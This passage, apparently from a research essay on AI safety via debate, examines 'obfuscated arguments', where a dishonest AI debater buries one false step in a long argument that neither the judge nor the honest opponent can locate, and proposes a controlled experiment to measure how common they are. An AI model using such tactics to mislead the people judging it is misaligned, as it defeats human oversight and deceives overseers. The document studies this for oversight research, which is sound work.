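Human referees also find many errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. They judged 13 of the proofs to be flawed and identified 24 separate errors, on average fewer than two per flawed proof. Like obfuscated arguments, these proofs failed at only a few steps, but the referees found those steps. The number of errors they missed is unknown.

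### When a program checks the proof

A proof in Lean removes most of the problem. The mathematician or model writes every definition and step in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows. However long a false argument is, Lean will stop at the first step that doesn't follow, so the honest debater no longer has to find that step.

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several independent AI reviews found nothing wrong with its arguments, but that translating them into Lean exposed gaps in two of the cases. GPT-5.6 Sol began the translation on 31 July, found the gaps by the next day and repaired them. On 9 August, a comparison with the manuscript showed that parts of the formal theorem still relied on extra assumptions, which were removed the next day.

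Those extra assumptions show where a dispute can continue. The checker confirms that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, but not that either means what people think. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) warns that a definition in Lean can be empty, which makes a theorem about it trivially true. The researchers had agents audit the meaning of new code as they wrote it, and checked the formal statements of the main results themselves. They describe the formal proof as strong evidence that does not replace their own mathematical analysis.

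Disputes of this kind have already arisen over prominent results. Liu describes an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, released in September 2026 with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and says critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reportedly about 17 million lines long. No judge could search a proof that long for a flaw, but a computer can check its steps, and people can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so an honest debater is much more likely to find a mistake in them.

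Cost used to limit this approach, and it still may. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*, which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, concluded that models could not yet formally prove most research-level mathematics in Lean on a reasonable budget. Formal proofs have since accompanied several major results, but people chose to put a great deal of effort into those projects. Formal proof also helps little with the bridge coating example. Lean can check the arithmetic that converts months in a chamber to years outdoors, but it can't check whether the samples had the same surface as real girders.

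### Policy

Suppose a city planning a tram line asks whether it will open within its budget of £800 million. The dishonest debater says yes and presents an estimate with 400 items, from rails to ticket machines. The honest debater is confident that the line will cost far more than planned, because most similar lines have, but can't say which item is too low.

This looks like a natural obfuscated argument. If one large item, such as the cost of moving underground pipes, is badly wrong, a random check will probably miss it. If every item is 20% too low, the judge will check one and find a difference small enough to be a matter of opinion. An experienced engineer would know to check the pipes first, but might not have the survey needed to settle the dispute.

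The honest debater can avoid arguing over each item in the estimate by citing the record of similar lines. A judge can understand in a minute that 17 of the last 20 tram projects went over budget. The dishonest debater will say that this line is different, and the two will then argue about which projects are comparable. Settling that still takes some judgement, but it involves 20 projects rather than 400 items. As with the perpetual-motion argument in the physics debates, the honest debater needs rules that allow a short argument about the whole to defeat a long argument about the parts.

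Many policy arguments are also less fragile than a proof because they combine several weak pieces of evidence. Suppose five pieces of evidence suggest that the tram will reduce car traffic: results from two other cities, a survey of commuters, the current crowding on buses, and the cost of parking. Suppose also that they are independent and that each doubles the odds that traffic will fall, starting from even odds.

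| State of the evidence | Odds that traffic falls | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five pieces are sound | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| One turns out to be worthless | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One actually points the other way | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| All five share a flaw that makes them worthless | 1 to 1 | 50% |

To defend the opposite conclusion, a dishonest debater would have to discredit several pieces of evidence, so an honest opponent would have several chances to catch a lie. The last row is the weak point, because all five pieces may depend on the same consultant's traffic model.

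Other policy arguments are chains of steps. The tram may reduce traffic only if the council finds the money, the builders finish, the trams run often enough and drivers decide to switch. Even in these arguments, a partial failure usually means a smaller benefit rather than none. Trams that run every fifteen minutes instead of every ten will still carry some passengers who would have driven.

Pooling evidence doesn't guarantee that the truth will win. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the choice between two immigration policies as an example where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. In their simplest model, the answer depends on separate facts, which the debaters take turns revealing truthfully. They prove that debate finds the right answer if each side can make at least as many statements as there are relevant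 facts, but this isn't guaranteed with fewer statements.

For example, suppose 30 equally important and independent facts bear on a policy, 18 in favour and 12 against. If each side may reveal ten, the judge sees ten facts on each side and concludes the case is balanced. The same happens with any equal limit up to twelve, when the opponents run out of facts. Every statement in such a debate is true, and the honest debater knows exactly what the judge hasn't heard, so the failure comes from the judge's limited time rather than from obfuscation. On broad policy questions, limited time may be the more common problem.

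### Forecasts and values

An obfuscated argument also requires both debaters to know that a conclusion is false, and for many forecasts neither debater knows this. A debater may give a reform a 70% chance of passing when the best estimate is 40%, and even if the reform passes, that doesn't show that 70% was a good estimate. A judge would need the results of many similar forecasts to tell good estimates from bad ones, and the decision has usually been made by the time those results arrive.

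A good forecaster's skill may also be hard to turn into an argument. In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes wrote that debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning. For example, an official who has watched fifty reforms go through a parliament may sense that the next one is in trouble without being able to say why. An honest debater with this kind of knowledge faces part of the obfuscation problem, because it knows something but has no argument that a judge could check. A dishonest debater can exploit this with a confident story and doesn't need an elaborate tree of claims.

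Value judgements are a further difficulty, because people who agree on everything the tram will do may still disagree about whether shorter journeys are worth the loss of a park. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on such questions. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions and kept the 145 that four language models answered consistently when the wording changed. They treated each model's usual answer as its belief, then had the models debate with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

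All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But the result could also arise because the judge and the debaters had similar opinions to begin with. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated and in what order. Debaters who shared the judge's opinions would win more often when they argued for their own beliefs, even if they argued just as well when lying.

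A separate comparison by Carro and colleagues suggests the opposite. They showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Models also included more evidence when arguing against their beliefs. A debater can evidently argue well for something it doesn't believe, at least as judged by another model.

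The study can't measure obfuscation because its questions have no correct answers, so nobody can say when the judge was wrong or whether a flawed argument led to the wrong verdict. It does show that other influences can easily decide a debate on a subjective question. The second speaker had a large advantage when the debaters spoke in turn. Also, when told that the judge held the opposite opinion, a model often chose to argue for that opinion instead of its own.

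### Common or rare?

One reason to think obfuscated arguments are common is that they require little. The list of components in the hospital system and the estimate for the tram line are ordinary documents, and an honest expert could reject either conclusion without knowing which entry was wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough or robust enough to verify through debate. Claims that something is safe, complete or free of errors often lack such an argument.

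Accidental errors also survive expert attention. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review that found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a very hard test that mathematicians wrote for AI systems. If specialists miss this many mistakes while trying to avoid them, a model that practises hiding mistakes may get considerably more past them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) draws on 6,018 papers that their authors withdrew because of critical errors but, like any collection of known errors, it leaves out the ones that nobody has found.

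One reason to think obfuscated arguments are rare is that nearly all the documented errors were overlooked, rather than impossible to find. Heartbleed lasted because too few people looked, and once it was found, a short test could demonstrate it. An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and people then confirmed errors and corrected the set. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports a very small test in which two models rejected flawed proofs of two theorems about differential equations every time. An honest debater has more reason to search for a flaw than most readers do, and already knows there is one to find.

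An honest debater can also sometimes rebut an argument without finding its flaw, by showing the judge a crashing program, a rusting bridge, a counterexample or the record of similar projects. A dishonest debater therefore needs a question on which no such evidence exists, and many relevant sub-claims that neither side can settle. A new scientific extrapolation or a claim that a large system has no flaws may meet these conditions. A question about a function's output does not, and many policy questions have a record of similar cases.

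Much therefore depends on how well an opponent can search for the error once it knows that the conclusion is false. In Toda's experiment, ChatGPT Pro accepted Tirole's result when asked only whether the proof was correct, but when asked about the faulty step, it found the gap and eventually constructed a counterexample. An honest debater would start somewhere between these positions, with good reason to reject the proposition but no hint about which step to question.

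## What would a fair test look like?

Nobody appears to have measured how often a debater who knows a conclusion is false can find the wrong step in a long argument for it. In May 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed "Do obfuscated arguments actually emerge as predicted?" as an open problem and called for a dataset to find out. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a list of research problems for the Alignment Project grant programme, also asks for debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments.

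These requests would produce different datasets. A collection of questions on which the strategy works would show that the strategy can work and give researchers questions for testing new protocols, but it would not show how common such questions are. To learn that, researchers have to choose the questions before anyone knows whether the strategy works on them.

No dataset of either kind seems to have appeared by October 2026. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round and made 60 awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement describes three of these projects, none about obfuscated arguments, but one of the other 57 might be. UK AISI had planned to open another round the following summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

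To run a fair test, researchers still need a set of long arguments in which someone has established which steps are false. They already have the software. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) comes with a Python library that can run different oversight protocols on any set of questions with known answers.

### The textbook proposal

Jacob Pfau's "proof advice" task would test how often an honest debater can find a stable argument about whether a hidden textbook proof uses a certain theorem. He suggested it under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. He expects models trained on checkable problems to become usable on harder-to-check ones anyway, so he thinks the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make them more reliable there.

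For example, the question might be whether a textbook proves that √2 is irrational by using unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. Suppose the book actually uses the older argument about even and odd numbers. The dishonest debater describes a correct proof by unique factorisation and points out that it also works for √3 and √5. The honest debater replies that the book is for beginners and that the even-and-odd proof needs less preparation.

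To test whether the honest case is stable, researchers could then weaken one piece of evidence, perhaps by telling the judge that the book is for second-year students, and see whether the verdict changes. UK AISI proposes similar experiments, with small changes to what people or models say in a debate. Establishing that the pieces of evidence are independent would be harder, because a book's level, chapter order and choice of proofs may all reflect one decision by its author. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this task, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists testing for independence on a given topic as an open problem.

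The hidden page makes the result difficult to interpret. If the honest debater loses, there may be no stable argument about what makes a proof natural, or the textbook's author may have made an unusual choice that nobody could have argued for from general principles. One remedy is to ask mathematicians who haven't seen the book which proof they would expect. If nearly all of them guess correctly, there is probably a good argument for the honest debater to find. If they split evenly, we can learn little about debate from the honest debater's loss.

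Even with that remedy, both debaters could see the proof in the book. A test of obfuscation needs debaters who know the answer but have to search for the error. Neither the reading tests nor the code and logic tests had such debaters.

### A design

The following procedure would come closer:

1. Draw questions at random from a large pool that nobody assembled with debate in mind, such as engineering proposals, bug reports or budget forecasts. Keep those for which later events settled the answer and an investigation found the cause.
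2. Pair each false claim with a true claim of the same kind.
3. Give each claim to two copies of the same model, with the same tools and the same time to think. Tell both copies whether the claim is true, but withhold the investigation.
4. Have one copy defend the claim in a fixed number of steps, each small enough for a person to check. Then have another model rewrite all the arguments in one style, without changing their content.
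5. Give specialists the investigation and ask them to mark every false step.
6. Let the opposing copy examine ten steps in depth, and record whether it identifies a false one.
7. Show a judge the argument and the opponent's objection, and ask how likely the claim is to be true.
8. Repeat all this with shorter and longer arguments.

Suppose two manufacturers each claimed that their coating would protect steel bridges for ten years. The first coating was still sound after ten years, but the second began to fail after three. Laboratory tests did not predict this failure because their heat altered the coating's chemistry. In two separate debates, a debater defends each manufacturer's claim with a 200-step argument based on the same kinds of laboratory evidence. The opponent in the second debate knows that the coating failed, but not why.

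Pairing claims this way makes it harder for the judge to rely on the subject matter. Carro and colleagues did something similar by hand, writing one correct and one incorrect statement on each of 100 subtopics. They also wrote a true and a false general view of each broader topic, so some judges started with a true view and others with a false one. A test of obfuscation could do the same to check whether judges are responding to the arguments or to their prior beliefs.

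In the sixth step, researchers should also check whether the dishonest debater knows where its argument fails. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may know no better than the reviewer where they are. To find out whether the debater knows, researchers could offer a fresh copy of it a reward for naming the false step. If the copy can name the step and the opponent can't, the argument isn't obfuscated.

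Telling the debaters only the answer makes the test rather hard on the honest side, because a real expert's reason for rejecting a claim often hints at where the argument for it fails, and a bare "this is false" does not. The researchers should therefore also run a second version in which the honest debater has the evidence an expert would normally have, such as photographs of the rusting bridge, and can argue however it likes. The first version would test whether the honest debater can find the flaw, and the second would test whether it loses the debate when it can't.

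### How many arguments?

If exactly one of the 200 steps is false and the opponent picks ten at random, it has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of including the false one. This assumes that it recognises the error once it examines the right step. Suppose that a knowledgeable opponent really finds the false step 15% of the time. The usual formula for the number of arguments needed to tell the two rates apart is

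*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is 0.05 and *p*₁ is 0.15. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 53 arguments. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when chance alone would produce only two or three successes. An exact binomial calculation gives 67 arguments, of which the opponent would have to find the flaw in at least eight.

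Each argument should come from a different question, because an opponent that understands one coating will probably do well on every argument about it.

Specialists would need about 2,200 hours to check 67 false arguments and 67 true ones at five minutes a step. At £50 an hour, this would cost roughly £112,000. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project's grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a single grant could fund a test of this size.

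Much of that cost is unavoidable, because the chance rate depends on how many steps are false. If an argument has three false steps instead of one, ten random checks will include at least one of them about 14% of the time. An experimenter who missed the two extra errors would see that rate and conclude that the opponent knew where to look, when it was only guessing. The specialists also have to check the true arguments in full, since an argument can have a false step and still reach the right conclusion.

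### What happens as arguments grow

A 15% success rate on 200 steps doesn't show how the rate changes with length, because two different kinds of engineer could achieve it. One kind rules out a fixed share of the steps at a glance and guesses among the rest. If that share is two thirds, they do three times as well as chance at any length, but their success rate still halves whenever the argument doubles in length. The other kind understands how the argument is organised. If they can tell which half of a longer argument contains the error nine times out of ten, their success rate falls by only a tenth with each doubling.

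| Steps | Ten random checks | Rules out two thirds of the steps | Picks the right half nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 30% | 17% |
| 200 | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| 800 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 12% |

By the same formula, telling the last two columns apart would take about 60 arguments of 800 steps each. The difference matters because the 2020 construction lets a dishonest debater lengthen an argument easily, and against the first engineer, the debater only has to keep adding steps.

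The table assumes a conjunctive argument with one false step. Chance rates differ for other arguments, so researchers should calculate the rate for each. The sampling method of Li and colleagues provides a baseline, because an opponent that doesn't know where the error is has at least a 1/ρ*ᵈ* chance of reaching a false sub-claim after *d* splits, where ρ is the argument's sensitivity. An opponent that scores no better than random choice adds no knowledge of its own, even if its score is high.

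Researchers could also keep the length fixed and use stronger models on both sides. If detection improved, obfuscation might be a temporary problem. If detection stayed level or got worse, the questions would be the kind UK AISI wants for studying future systems, where more capable models do no better.

### Can the judge tell the difference?

The judge's task is to tell true arguments from false ones. A simple measure is the share of matched pairs in which the judge gives the true claim the higher probability. A judge who guesses will average 50%. Some judges may already know a little about coatings, so a second group should see only the claims. The benefit of the arguments should be measured by how much the first group outscores the second.

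On the same assumptions as before, distinguishing 65% from 50% takes about 85 pairs. Having ten people judge each pair does not reduce that number much if they all make the same mistakes. UK AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time.

The judge needs a precise question as well. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. They point out that a judge who notices faulty reasoning may then have to work out the answer independently, which is harder than recognising a specific error. A fair test should therefore have the judge decide separately whether the argument holds up and whether the claim is true.

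### Reading the results

The two measures have to go together, because each can be poor for reasons that have nothing to do with obfuscation.

| Opponent finds the false step | Judge separates true from false | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About as often as chance | No | The arguments are obfuscated |
| About as often as chance | Yes | False arguments have a recognisable mark |
| Usually | No | The judge can't follow a correct objection |
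| Usually | Yes | Debate works on these questions |

The second row would be good news, and would contradict what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their physics arguments.

The result in the first row would be strong evidence that obfuscated arguments arise for realistic questions if it appeared on most of a random sample of questions. If it appeared only on questions that someone had searched for, obfuscated arguments would look more like a special case. If honest debaters won the open version of the debates by citing outside evidence, obfuscated arguments would exist on those questions but do little damage.

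An opponent that fails to beat chance may still have some idea where the false step is. If it found the false step in three of 67 arguments, its true rate could be as high as about 12%. This uncertainty makes little difference to a judge, because the opponent would still miss the false step in at least about 88% of the arguments. Similarly, a rate of 15% would show that the opponent had some idea where to look, but debate would still work poorly because the opponent would miss the false step in 85% of the arguments.

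### What could spoil it

A fair test needs a capable dishonest debater. If a model writes clumsy false arguments, a high detection rate reflects the writer more than the questions. Researchers could train the writer or, more cheaply, select the best of many attempts, as Arcadia Alignment did. Arcadia's full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. Leaving out the rebuttals would cut that to 2,550 calls, or about $25 if every call costs the same. The researchers would keep the false arguments that critics most often failed to refute, then have the opponent try again to refute them, because some will have survived by luck. Arcadia plans to move on to questions that are harder to verify and is interested in protocols that split problems into sub-claims, so its method may soon be closer to what this test needs.

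The test would be better with some arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Researchers could build these from the formal logic tree, using secret coin tosses to decide which propositions are true. An opponent that beats chance on them must be picking up some accidental clue, such as a difference in wording between true and false steps. A few arguments with obvious mistakes would also show whether the opponent is trying.

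For some questions, a wrong argument has no clearly false step. A budget forecast can turn out wrong because 30 estimates were each slightly low, and specialists may disagree about which of them count as errors. If two specialists working separately often mark different steps as errors, the question doesn't belong in the main analysis. The drawback of excluding it is that such disagreements may be typical of policy questions. Kenton and colleagues expect that debates on ambiguous or subjective questions may go differently from debates on mathematics, and that judges will find it harder to detect plausible but unsound arguments on such questions.

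The choice of questions can bias the result in either direction. A team that looks for questions with many unsettled sub-claims is almost guaranteed to find obfuscated arguments. But including only cases where an investigation found the cause favours flaws that people can eventually find. UK AISI raises a similar concern about tests whose answers experts can easily check, because such tasks may be unusually well suited to oversight and so hide its failures. Recording how long each investigation took and what new evidence it needed would partly check for this bias. If opponents find the flaws that took investigators an afternoon but miss those that took a year, a high average detection rate would be a misleading guide to cases that nobody has solved yet.
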